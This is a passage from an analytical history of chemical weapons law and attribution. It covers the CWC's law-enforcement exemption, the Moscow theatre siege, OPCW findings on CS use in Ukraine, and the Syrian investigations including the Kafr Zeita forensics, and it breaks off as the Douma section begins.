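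The Matsumoto attack therefore led the police to the plant 142 days later, when the laboratory reported on the soil. The subway attack came another 124 days after that, and for most of that time the police had enough signs to act but had not decided to. Planning a search in secret while a newspaper published its report was dangerous, because the report told Aum that it was under suspicion while it was still free to respond. However, the report also made Aum destroy most of its sarin. A search in December might have found all of it, but Aum still had about 20 litres then and could have used it against the officers.

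## 2002 to 2026: the law-enforcement exemption, from the Moscow theatre to Ukraine

Nobody has argued that Aum's sarin attacks were lawful. Tear gas and anaesthetics are harder cases, because the CWC allows states to use some toxic chemicals on people for law enforcement but forbids using them in war. In October 2002, Russian forces filled a Moscow theatre with an anaesthetic while television crews waited outside. Lawyers still disagree about whether this broke the treaty.

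### What police may do and soldiers may not

Article II.9(d) of the CWC lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the purposes for which the general purpose criterion lets states hold toxic chemicals. The treaty counts a chemical as toxic even if it only incapacitates people temporarily, so without this exemption, police forces that stock tear gas would be holding chemical weapons.

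The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that quickly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. The best known is the tear gas CS. In Article I.5, members promise not to use such agents "as a method of warfare". Soldiers therefore may not fire CS into an enemy trench, although police may still fire it at rioters.

In war, soldiers may lawfully use high explosive but not a mild irritant such as tear gas. One reason is that armies tend to use the two together. American troops in Vietnam used CS to drive enemy fighters out of bunkers and tunnels and into gunfire. Another is that soldiers who see a cloud coming cannot tell whether it is tear gas or nerve agent, and may reply with something worse. Schelling's argument for "no gas" over "some gas" also applies. The police exemption keeps "no gas" as the rule for war,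 but it leaves members to argue about what counts as war.

Article I.5 is also open to argument, because the treaty does not define "method of warfare". A US presidential order of 1975 allows American forces, with the president's approval, to use riot control agents defensively to save lives, for example when an enemy shelters behind civilians. When the Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it insisted that the order stay in force.

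Article III requires members to declare only the name, structural formula and registry number of each riot control agent they hold, not the amounts or sites. Other members therefore cannot tell from a declaration whether a state has enough CS for a few riots or for a long war, or whether the police or the army holds it.

| Chemical | Use by police | Use in war | What the holder must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
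| CS and other riot control agents | Lawful | Banned | The chemical's identity, but no amounts or sites |
| Unscheduled anaesthetic, released as an aerosol | Disputed, though most members that voted in 2021 said no | Banned | Nothing, if the exemption covers it |
| Sarin | Banned | Banned | Amounts and sites |

### The Dubrovka theatre

On 23 October 2002, about 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow during a musical and took more than 900 people hostage. They had explosives and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, security forces released an aerosol into the hall, and many people inside lost consciousness. The forces then stormed the building and killed the hostage-takers.

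Russian investigators counted 129 dead hostages, about one in seven of those held. A survivors' organisation puts the number at 174. The hostage-takers had shot a few of the dead, but most died from the combined effects of the gas and a badly organised rescue.

It was clear at once that Russian forces had used a chemical, but not which one. Four days later the health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said that it was based on derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, and that such compounds could not in themselves be called lethal. The government never named the exact substances. Opioids have a well-known antidote, but nobody had told the doctors what kind of gas to expect.

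Nearly ten years later, chemists at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, identified two of the substances as carfentanil and remifentanil, both relatives of fentanyl. Riches and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties Reveals Carfentanil and Remifentanil Use*, found traces of both on clothing from two British survivors and a breakdown product of carfentanil in urine from a third survivor. They could not work out the proportions of the mixture.

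Finding sarin at Matsumoto was enough to show that someone had committed a serious crime. But identifying the two chemicals used in Moscow did not settle whether their use was lawful, because both have medical or veterinary uses and neither is on the CWC's schedules.

In December 2011, the European Court of Human Rights found in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* that Russia had not violated the right to life by storming the theatre or using the gas. The hostage-takers posed a real threat of mass killing, and the judges thought the gas, though dangerous, had left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue went well. But the court found that Russia had violated that right by planning the rescue poorly and failing to investigate it properly.

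The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, so it did not decide whether the gas was lawful under the CWC. A government that wants to use an anaesthetic in a siege could still cite the first part of the judgment. In *Beware the Siren's Song*, Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis (2003) give a reason to doubt that such a gas can be made safe: people in a crowd receive uneven doses and differ in how much they can tolerate. They calculated that even a drug with a far wider safety margin than any known anaesthetic would kill about a tenth of its victims. If they are right, better ambulances would have saved many people in Moscow, but probably not all.

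### Does the exemption cover anaesthetics?

Some lawyers think the law-enforcement exemption lets police use chemicals other than riot control agents. They argue that because the treaty describes law enforcement as "including" riot control, the term must also cover other things, and that the treaty does not say police may use only riot control agents. The negotiators had defined those agents two paragraphs earlier and could have named them here. Some states also execute prisoners by lethal injection, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule that allowed only riot control agents. The American lawyer David Fidler defended a reading of this kind in *The Meaning of Moscow* (2005), though he thought human rights law would limit such chemicals to extreme situations.

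Their opponents point to the rules on declarations. Riot control agents are the only chemicals that members must declare because they hold them for police use. On the wider reading, a state would have to declare its tear gas but not a far more dangerous sedative. It seems unlikely that the negotiators intended this. The treaty also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its purpose, and a gas that may kill one hostage in seven is poorly suited to police work. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in 2013 that riot control agents are the only toxic chemicals police should use as weapons.

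The wording gives some support to the wider reading, at least for executions, while the treaty's purpose favours the narrower one for anything that resembles a weapon. The choice also affects hidden production, because if police may use anaesthetic gas, a state may lawfully develop it, produce it and store munitions filled with it. An inspector who found the factory could not call it a breach without showing that the gas was meant for the army.

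Even the wider reading helps Russia only if the siege was a law-enforcement matter. Russia called it terrorism, but a critic could answer that the hostage-takers belonged to one side in the war in Chechnya, so Russian forces had used a toxic chemical against an enemy in that war. The siege took place in a theatre far from the front, which supports Russia's description, but the treaty has no test for such cases.

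After years of discussion, the OPCW's members adopted the understanding on 1 December 2021 that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. Such decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so the proposal passed easily, but the 85 members in favour were fewer than half of the OPCW's 193.

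Russia, China and Iran were among the ten. Opponents objected that a majority could not add a ban to the treaty by calling it an interpretation, and that members should have used the amendment procedure. They also complained that nobody had properly defined "central nervous system-acting chemicals". The objection about procedure has some merit, because under the general law of treaties an agreed interpretation carries most weight when all the parties accept it. The objection about definitions is weaker, since the CWC already relies on other broad definitions.

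The decision makes it much harder for a government to justify another operation like the one in Moscow. It does not cover injections. It also requires no new declarations or inspections, so a state that secretly kept such aerosols would be no easier to catch than before.

### Tear gas on the Ukrainian front

The law is clearer in Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022. Both states belong to the CWC and their armies are at war, so either side breaks Article I.5 if it drops a CS grenade into an enemy trench. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. It does not claim that the police exemption applies, so the two governments disagree mainly about the facts.

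Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council in March that Russian forces drop gas munitions from drones to force soldiers out of their shelters. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Western intelligence had found the Russians using the same tactic and then firing on the soldiers in the open. American troops used CS the same way in Vietnam.

Ukraine's count of such incidents has risen quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog finds prohibited CS tear gas use against Ukraine forces* (2024) reports 626 between the 2022 invasion and early 2024, and 715 in May 2024 alone. Quell's *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* puts the total at more than 14,000 by November 2026, with soldiers needing medical attention in about 3,000 cases.

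These are Kyiv's own figures, and no outside body has verified them. Ukraine (2025) acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of its cases involved unspecified munitions. The total is therefore better evidence that soldiers often report gas than of how many attacks took place or which chemical each involved.

In May 2024, after the US State Department accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, the OPCW said both sides' claims were insufficiently substantiated. Its laboratories later confirmed tear gas at several places on the front. By March 2026, the results Ukraine cited from three OPCW visits concerned only riot control agents.

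### The grenade near Illinka

The first confirmation came from a trench near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. According to OPCW (2024), five Ukrainian border guards there heard a drone approach on 20 September 2024 and then something hit the ground. About ten minutes later, one of them found a silver-coloured grenade with Cyrillic markings. He noticed a pungent smell, began to salivate heavily and left. His eyes watered for about five minutes and his nose stayed blocked for about 20.

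Two days later, Ukrainian investigators filmed the scene and collected the grenade and two samples of soil. An OPCW team then came to Ukraine to receive the samples. It checked the seals, interviewed witnesses and experts without Ukrainian officials in the room, and compared the timing of phone messages about the grenade with the official records. Two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. One also found a very low level in soil about ten metres away.

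The OPCW published its findings on 18 November 2024, 59 days after the incident. Its team did not collect the samples, so the findings depend partly on Ukraine's honesty. But to fake the incident, someone would have had to plant a grenade and also coordinate the witnesses, the films and the phone messages.

The OPCW did not say who had dropped the chemical and stressed that it had not tried to identify the source (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024). Ukraine had asked for technical assistance, and Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes OPCW staff as saying their mandate did not include finding out where the grenades came from.

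Two more reports followed in 2025. In February, OPCW (2025) reported CS in all the grenades the Ukrainians had collected from an observation post and a resting position. In June, OPCW (2025) reported CS in grenades found near another observation post and, at very low levels, on the frame of a wrecked drone. The traces link CS to a drone but do not show who was flying it.

Russia objected that even these limited inquiries went too far. Its mission argued, according to TASS, that technical assistance covers only assessing incidents, not interviewing witnesses or other investigative work. In September 2026 its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, questioned the experts' honesty and pointed out that the OPCW had still not named a culprit, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026). These complaints are hard to reconcile, because an OPCW team that kept to Russia's narrow mandate could never name a culprit.

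### The November 2026 report

Ukraine itself named the Russian military as responsible, in a 79-page report that the OPCW circulated to all members on 17 November 2026, 788 days after the incident. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), Ukraine was the first member to use a 2018 procedure that lets a state ask for the OPCW's expert help with its own investigation.

In addition to the laboratory results, the investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the drone dropping the grenade. They also traced the grenade's origins and concluded, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, that a state-owned Russian defence company mass-produces such grenades and transfers them to a military arsenal, which supplies units at the front.

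If this is correct, Russia also broke the CWC before anyone dropped the grenade. A state may lawfully make CS grenades for its police, and armies use CS to train soldiers with gas masks. But under the general purpose criterion, grenades that an arsenal supplies for use against enemy trenches are chemical weapons while still in their crates. Russia's declaration could not have revealed this, because it did not have to list amounts or storage sites. As with Aum's plant, investigators learned about the supply by tracing it back from an attack.

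Ukrainian prosecutors then named a suspect, the colonel who commanded Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment. They allege that, on his orders, his troops dropped at least seven CS grenades near Illinka and another village between September 2024 and January 2025. No court has tried him.

The OPCW's staff confirmed that Ukraine had collected, documented and preserved its evidence in line with the organisation's standards, but they did not endorse the conclusion that Russian forces were responsible. Some governments came close to treating the confirmation as a finding against Russia. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain cited the OPCW's approval of the method, then immediately said that Russia was violating the treaty. But Britain also asked for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible",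 which it would not have needed if the OPCW had already identified them.

Tarabrin responded at the members' annual conference on 26 November. TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev’s report on chemical incidents if warranted* quotes him as saying the report rested on "a fabricated publication from a fake and no longer existing Telegram channel". He also said that nobody could verify where its documents came from, and that Russian experts would assess them "if deemed appropriate".

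His objection to the video has some merit. If the channel has disappeared, outsiders will find it harder to check who posted the video and when, and the footage alone might show another attack or a staged one. But the objection does not affect the earlier evidence that a CS grenade landed in the trench, since the OPCW had confirmed the CS without relying on Telegram. Ukraine says its own forces do not use such grenades, and the opposing troops were about eight kilometres away, so a Russian drone is by far the most likely explanation. The case against a particular colonel is harder to judge from outside, because no independent body has publicly tested the Ukrainian evidence about orders on which it depends.

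Russia has made its own accusations. In TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Tarabrin accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin and riot control agents, and recalls that Russia asked the OPCW for technical help in July 2025. The Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW (2025) also reported finding improvised explosive devices and vials of toxic chemicals in Ilinka, a town in the Donetsk region and not the village where the border guards were. Such a find would need the same checks on samples and witnesses as Ukraine's grenade before it could show who made the devices.

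On 25 November, officials from 34 states and the EU called for an immediate end to the use of toxic chemicals and riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine. (The signatories listed in Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026) add up to 35 states, including Ukraine.) The officials wrote, in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, that the next steps should include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW. Their statement already held the Russian armed forces responsible for the attack near Illinka.

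By then, the United States and Britain had imposed sanctions on Russian officials and organisations over chemical attacks (Kyiv Independent, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). A finding by the OPCW might persuade governments that do not want to rely on Ukraine's word. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) already identifies those responsible for chemical attacks, but its mandate covers only Syria.

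## 2013 to 2026: finding out who used chemical weapons in Syria

Four international bodies have investigated chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011. Two could only establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, while the other two could also name the user.

| Body | Who set it up | Could it name the user? | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission | UN Secretary-General, March 2013 | No | Final report in December 2013 |
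| Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) | OPCW Director-General, April 2014 | No | No end date |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) | UN Security Council, August 2015 | Yes | Russian veto in November 2017 |
| Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) | OPCW members, June 2018 | Yes | No end date |

### Ghouta

The Syrian government asked for the first investigation. It accused rebels of firing a poison rocket at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, on 19 March 2013 and killing 25 people. Two days later the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, set up a mission under investigative powers that the General Assembly had strengthened in 1987. France and Britain asked him to investigate other sites too. An advance team waited in Cyprus for five weeks without getting into Syria, according to the mission's final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013).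 Meanwhile the UN kept telling the Syrian government that all credible allegations had to be considered, not only its own.

The mission reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around the capital. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400.

Unusually, trained investigators were already in the city. United Nations (2013) reports that the two sides agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. A sniper fired on the team's convoy on the first day. The team had two hours in one suburb and five and a half hours in two others. It examined 36 survivors and took samples from 34 of them, and almost all had been exposed to sarin. Most of the 30 samples it collected from the impact sites and their surroundings contained sarin or related chemicals.

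The mission reported on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. It found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin, but it did not say who had fired them. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that the findings proved the government's guilt (Charbonneau and Nichols, *U.N. Confirms Sarin Used in Syria Attack; U.S., UK, France Blame Assad*).

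Outsiders tried to work out the rest from the technical appendices, which gave the direction from which some rockets had come. Human Rights Watch plotted two of these directions on a map and found that the lines crossed at a Republican Guard base. The weapons analysts Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol later calculated that the larger type of rocket could fly only about two kilometres, too short a range to have reached Ghouta from that base. Other researchers replied that government forces had also held positions within two kilometres. Most governments other than Syria's allies blame the Syrian army, but no UN or OPCW body has named a culprit for Ghouta. The JIM and the IIT could investigate only attacks that the FFM had confirmed, and the FFM did not yet exist in 2013.

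By December the United Nations mission had received 16 allegations, investigated seven and found that someone had used chemical weapons in five. One of the five was in Saraqib, where the woman described earlier died of sarin poisoning. The Syrian government had reported three of the five, and its soldiers were among the casualties in those three attacks, so each side could cite the mission's findings against the other.

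### Why the first two bodies could not name the user

The Secretary-General's power to investigate did not prevent his experts from naming who had used chemical weapons. In 1986, experts working under an earlier form of that power named Iraqi forces, but their host was Iran, the country that had been attacked. The experts sent to Syria in 2013 needed visas and a ceasefire from a government that was itself a suspect, and such a government is more likely to admit experts who will not accuse it.

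The two tasks also call for different evidence. Blood and soil samples can prove exposure to sarin. To show who fired a rocket, investigators need flight records, intercepted messages, satellite images and people who know how an army gives orders. Governments hold much of this evidence and may not want to share it.

The OPCW again separated establishing use from assigning blame when it set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) on 29 April 2014, after repeated reports of chlorine attacks. The FFM determines whether someone has used toxic chemicals as weapons, and the OPCW states that the mission's mandate does not include identifying who was responsible. The Director-General created it on his own general authority, without a vote of the members, which would have been much harder to justify if the mission had the power to accuse a member state. The FFM examined more than 70 alleged attacks and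 confirmed use or likely use in about 20.

The advantage of the division is that a government can accept that chlorine injured people in a village without first agreeing on who dropped it. But two teams have to investigate the same attack, and the second cannot start until the first has finished.

### The JIM and Khan Shaykhun

The Security Council created the JIM on 7 August 2015 with Resolution 2235, which Russia supported. Its task was to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments involved in attacks that the FFM had confirmed (United Nations, 2016).

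The JIM examined nine attacks from 2014 and 2015 and named a culprit in four. It held the Syrian government responsible for dropping chlorine from helicopters on Talmenes in April 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015. It found that the Islamic State group had used mustard in Marea in August 2015. In 2017 it attributed a second mustard attack, at Umm Hawsh in September 2016, to the same group.

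Its most important case was Khan Shaykhun, a town in Idlib province where sarin killed about 90 people on 4 April 2017. Three days later, the United States fired missiles at the airbase it said the attack had come from. According to headlines on the OPCW's *Fact-Finding Mission (FFM)* page, the Director-General announced laboratory proof of sarin on 19 April, and the FFM confirmed the use of chemical weapons on 30 June. On 26 October, 205 days after the attack, the JIM reported that it was confident that the Syrian government was responsible.

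The JIM's experts concluded that an aerial bomb had made the crater where the sarin was released. The sarin contained impurities that matched those in samples from Syria's stockpile. Russia and Syria objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on samples others had collected. The JIM itself reported that hospitals had recorded 57 patients as arriving before the attack. It could not tell whether this came from poor record-keeping in an emergency or an attempt to stage evidence. The records are a good reason for caution about the patient numbers, but they do not explain the crater or the impurities.

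Russia had vetoed an extension of the JIM's mandate two days before the report came out. It vetoed two more attempts in November, and the JIM closed on the 17th.

For the next 19 months, no international body had both the power and the staff to say who was behind a chemical attack in Syria. The attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma that April both happened during this time. The Syrian air force had also used gas while the JIM was working, so we can't conclude that the veto caused these attacks.

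### What the IIT may and may not decide

The OPCW's members got around the Security Council veto by voting in their own conference, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018, a large majority told the OPCW's staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began this work in June 2019. The 2018 decision also created the procedure that Ukraine later used for its own investigation.

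The IIT looks for "reasonable grounds" to believe that a particular person, group or government took part in an attack. In its fifth report, OPCW (2026), the team writes that this standard rests on a sufficient and reliable body of information and that international commissions of inquiry commonly use it. Criminal courts require stronger proof, usually beyond reasonable doubt. The IIT weighs all its evidence together, so a finding supported by many other sources can stand despite one weak witness or laboratory test.

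The IIT cannot find anyone guilty of a crime or force anyone to hand over evidence. Nor can it make a final ruling that a state has broken the CWC, which is a matter for the OPCW's member states. It passes its files to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. Prosecutors can go further on their own. In 2023, French judges issued an arrest warrant for Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, over the Ghouta attack. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he had still been head of state when the judges issued it. He had since lost office and the immunity that came with it, and judges issued a new warrant within days.

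| Place | Attack | IIT report | Delay | Agent | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 3 years | Sarin, and chlorine on the 25th | Syrian air force |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months | Mustard | Islamic State group |
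| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The Marea attack in this table took place eleven days after the one the JIM investigated. The finding on Douma is still in dispute.

The delays grew partly because the IIT moved on to older attacks. In the Kafr Zeita case, more than half of the delay came before the IIT could begin. The FFM took until January 2022 to conclude that someone had used a chlorine cylinder there as a weapon (OPCW, 2022). The IIT opened its investigation two years later, in March 2024, and took 22 months to complete it.

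The Khan Shaykhun case suggests that having two investigative bodies need not cause such delays. The FFM and the JIM together took less than seven months, although neither reached the town. But the attack was notorious and killed many people, and most cases got far less attention.

### The cylinder at Kafr Zeita

In the autumn of 2016 the opposition held Kafr Zeita, a town about 30 kilometres north of the city of Hama, and rebel groups were advancing towards Hama and its airbase. On the evening of 1 October, aircraft spotters warned that a helicopter was approaching. Witnesses in a valley outside the town then heard an impact, but not the loud explosion they expected from a bomb. A smell like chlorine cleaning products spread from a yellow gas cylinder, about 300 metres from a hospital built into a cave. Nobody died, but the OPCW counted 62 people with symptoms, 35 of whom received hospital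 treatment.

The IIT reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, 29 of which the FFM had taken earlier. It also had results from 13 samples. Two toxicologists found that the patients' symptoms were consistent with chlorine exposure, though other irritants can cause the same symptoms.

Time had affected some witnesses' memories. At least 14 described a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the sun had set at 18:16 and the IIT places the attack between 19:00 and 19:40, so they must have misremembered at least the light. The IIT's time is probably right, because the first alert on social media appeared at 19:17. The weather evidence is also fairly thin. It matched the light wind that witnesses remembered, but the readings came from Latakia, on the coast.

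The investigators had much better physical evidence because the OPCW had kept the cylinder since April 2017. In October 2024 they took 12 new samples from its rust, its paint and the broken brass valve in its neck.

Rust that forms inland normally contains almost no chloride, the form that chlorine takes after it has reacted. Two laboratories found 2.9 milligrams per gram in rust from inside the cylinder, which showed that the cylinder had held chlorine. On the outside, they found 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams per gram at the neck but 0.2 and 0.3 on the body, roughly as expected if chlorine had escaped from the broken top and thinned out as it spread.

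The paint showed a similar pattern. It contained fatty acids, which can take up chlorine, and the IIT commissioned research to find a compound that would reveal this. The chemists chose DCOA. The paint near the neck had 21 times as much of it as the paint further down. But bleach can also produce DCOA, so investigators could not rule out from the paint alone that someone had splashed the cylinder with household bleach.

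Corrosion on the broken brass valve pointed to chlorine gas. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas draws zinc out of the surface, leaving reddish copper behind. The valve was 62 per cent copper inside but about 95 per cent copper just under its corroded surface. A forensic laboratory then exposed fresh brass to different chemicals. Chlorine gas turned it red-brown within 30 minutes, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid caused only slight browning in a day. Photographs from the morning after the attack show that the valve's surface was red-brown.

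These photographs matter more than any of the laboratory results. Other people had the cylinder for more than six months before the OPCW received it, so in theory someone could have treated it with chlorine during that time. But the photographs show that the valve was already red-brown about 15 hours after the attack, and a munitions specialist confirmed that the cylinder in them was the one in the OPCW's store.

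### Could someone have staged it?

Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons and often said that its enemies had staged attacks to discredit it. It also argued that gas would have been militarily useless in an open valley. The IIT tested two main versions of the staging theory.

In the first, someone brought an empty commercial cylinder to the valley, damaged it and faked the chemical traces. The damage is hard to explain this way. A ballistics expert calculated that the cylinder had hit rocky ground at about 120 metres per second, or 430 kilometres an hour. There were no tall buildings nearby, and the valley is only 20 to 30 metres deep. An object that falls 30 metres reaches at most

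v = √(2 × 9.8 × 30) ≈ 24 metres per second,

which is a fifth of the speed required. The FFM had found no trace of explosives on the metal, and the expert thought that reproducing the bulge in some other way would have taken great skill. The hoaxers would also have needed several chemicals to imitate the traces in the rust, paint and brass, all of them stronger towards the neck.

In the second version, someone moved a cylinder from an earlier chlorine attack to Kafr Zeita, so its damage and traces would have been genuine. The IIT again based its answer on the colour of the brass. The valve on a cylinder from the 2018 Saraqib attack was red-brown within 12 hours, but a pale crust had covered it 14 days later. The Kafr Zeita valve must therefore have been exposed to chlorine only recently.

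This comparison is weaker than the IIT's confident wording suggests. It uses one cylinder, photographed in winter, and nobody recorded how the colour changed between the first day and the fourteenth. A cylinder used three or four days earlier might have looked much the same. The IIT therefore also had to rely on the lack of reports of another chlorine cylinder attack nearby in the relevant period.

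It gave one more argument against both versions. Fragments at the site came from a type of metal frame that nobody had recorded before, but that the Syrian air force used repeatedly in later chlorine attacks. Hoaxers who wanted to blame the government would presumably have copied a weapon it was already known to use, since they could hardly have guessed what it would use the following year.

The markings on the cylinder contributed much less. They showed that a Chinese company had made it in 2001 to hold chlorine. In a March 2026 correction, the OPCW added a caution about these markings because industrial gas cylinders are meant for many uses (OPCW, 2026).

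### From the cylinder to the air force

Once the IIT had concluded that the cylinder fell from an aircraft, it had to work out whose aircraft it was. An expert simulated more than 40,000 drops. A cylinder dropped from either a helicopter or a plane could have caused the damage, but a plane would have had to fly unusually low and slowly, on a course that no witness described. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter.

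The team then looked at 13 airbases within range. Opposition groups held six of them but had no manned aircraft, and the IIT judged Aleppo's airport unsuitable. Satellite images showed suitable helicopters, Russian-designed Mi-8/17s, at only four of the other six. Hama was the closest of these four to Kafr Zeita, and at least five of the people watching for aircraft that evening said the helicopter had come from there. Images showed four such helicopters at Hama on 13 September and five on 5 October.

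The new Syrian government gave the IIT the flight records from Hama for that day, and they list no take-off at the right time. The IIT's experts answered that the air force might well have left a secret chemical mission out of the records. How much the missing entry matters depends on how often the air force left out such flights. If it left out nine in ten, an entry would be almost as likely to be missing whether or not the helicopter flew, but if it left out one in ten, the missing entry would be strong evidence against the IIT's account. The experts judged only that an omission would fit the air force's habits of secrecy, so this remains the weakest part of the case.

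Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria and shared control of the airspace. The IIT found nothing to indicate that any state other than Syria was involved. It concluded that the helicopter belonged to the Syrian air force and was flying for the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit that was trying to stop the advance on Hama. It also received recordings said to be of the pilot talking to the control tower, but could not authenticate them.

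The evidence is strongest that chlorine was used and that it was dropped from the air, and somewhat weaker on which airbase and unit the aircraft came from. But the case against the Syrian government does not depend heavily on identifying the airbase, because the government's opponents had no helicopters.

The IIT could not establish who ordered this attack, though it had information that the high command had delegated the authority to use chlorine to commanders in the field.

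### Access after Assad

Assad's government never let the IIT into Syria. The government fell on 8 December 2024, and two months later the first IIT member entered the country, with the OPCW's Director-General. The new president promised full access. Members of the team returned in June and September 2025, and on the second visit officials gave them documents. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation.

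Even then, security and practical problems kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita. The team thought it would have found little there after nine years, particularly since the cave hospital had been destroyed in 2021. Access would have been far more useful in 2016. The flight records were useful mainly because they gave the investigators a discrepancy to explain.

In *Syria* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) welcomed the report and said the EU was ready to consider more sanctions on members of the old government. By then that government had been out of power for over a year. The first IIT report had led the OPCW's members to suspend Syria's right to vote in April 2021, while Assad was still president. In 1994 the US Senate committee had expected roughly this kind of sanction to be too weak.

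### How many attacks have an official culprit?

In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, published a count of 336 credible chemical attacks in the war. It blamed the government for about 98 per cent of them and the Islamic State group for the rest. About nine in ten of the 336 attacks came after Ghouta. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a campaigning group, counted 222. The totals differ partly because the two organisations set different standards for including an attack, and neither could investigate each case as the IIT did at Kafr Zeita.

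The JIM named a culprit for six attacks. The IIT's five reports attribute six more to Assad's forces and one to the Islamic State group, according to *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* by Abdulghany, the Syrian Network's director. Together, these 13 attacks make up about 4 per cent of the Berlin institute's total. The Islamic State group accounts for three of the 13, a much larger share than in the wider count. The official cases are therefore a poor guide to how much each side used chemical weapons. The IIT chose its cases partly for their severity and the quality of the evidence, not to represent the war as a whole.

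A Syrian commander could expect outsiders to notice a large gas attack within hours, but he had little reason to fear that an international body would name his unit soon enough to matter. Foreign governments accused Syria much faster than international bodies did, and the United States twice responded with missiles. But most chlorine attacks killed few people or none, and did not lead to missile strikes.

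No standing body like the IIT exists for countries other than Syria. In May 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and imposed sanctions in June. Sudan denied the charge. An official attribution there would need a new decision by the OPCW's members or the UN, or a request for help from Sudan.

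## 2018 to 2026: the dispute over the Douma attack

Douma lies about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus, in the belt of suburbs that sarin rockets hit in 2013. By April 2018 it was the last part of that belt that rebels still held. The Syrian army had besieged the area for five years, and Jaysh al-Islam ("Army of Islam"), the rebel group that held Douma, was refusing to surrender. Talks broke down on 6 April and the bombing resumed.

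On the evening of 7 April, residents began posting reports of a gas attack. Their videos showed bodies in an apartment block with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder lay on a bed in an empty flat a few streets away. More than 100 people went to a nearby hospital, most of them with mild symptoms.

The next morning, Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender. Syria and Russia have argued that a gas attack would have been militarily pointless. But according to the IIT's third report, OPCW (2023), people with knowledge of the talks told the team that the attack had helped force the surrender by putting pressure on civilians.

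### Two weeks without inspectors

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Residents report a gas attack at two buildings |
| 8 April | Jaysh al-Islam agrees to surrender |
| 9 April | Russian officers visit the apartment block, and Russia reports no sign of chemical weapons |
| 12 April | Russian military police begin to patrol Douma |
| 14 April | The United States, Britain and France bomb Syrian government sites |
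| 21 April | The FFM reaches the apartment block |
| 25 April | The FFM reaches the flat with the cylinder on the bed |

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, so by 21 April the FFM could look only for traces of the gas. The dead had already been buried, and the inspectors never examined the bodies. Photographs show that someone had turned the roof cylinder over, removed most of its metal frame and added some cloths. Syria kept both cylinders, and in July 2021 it told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed them.

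The investigators lost evidence because of the delay, but it also makes some of the surviving evidence harder to dismiss. Syria and Russia controlled the buildings for most of those two weeks, and they had no reason to plant traces of chlorine. Anyone on the rebel side who wanted to fake an attack had only the first few days to do it.

Three governments had punished Syria with air strikes a week before any inspector entered the apartment block, so they had a stake in the investigation's result. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) describes how Assad's defenders then claimed that someone had manipulated the investigation to justify the strikes.

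### What the FFM and the IIT found

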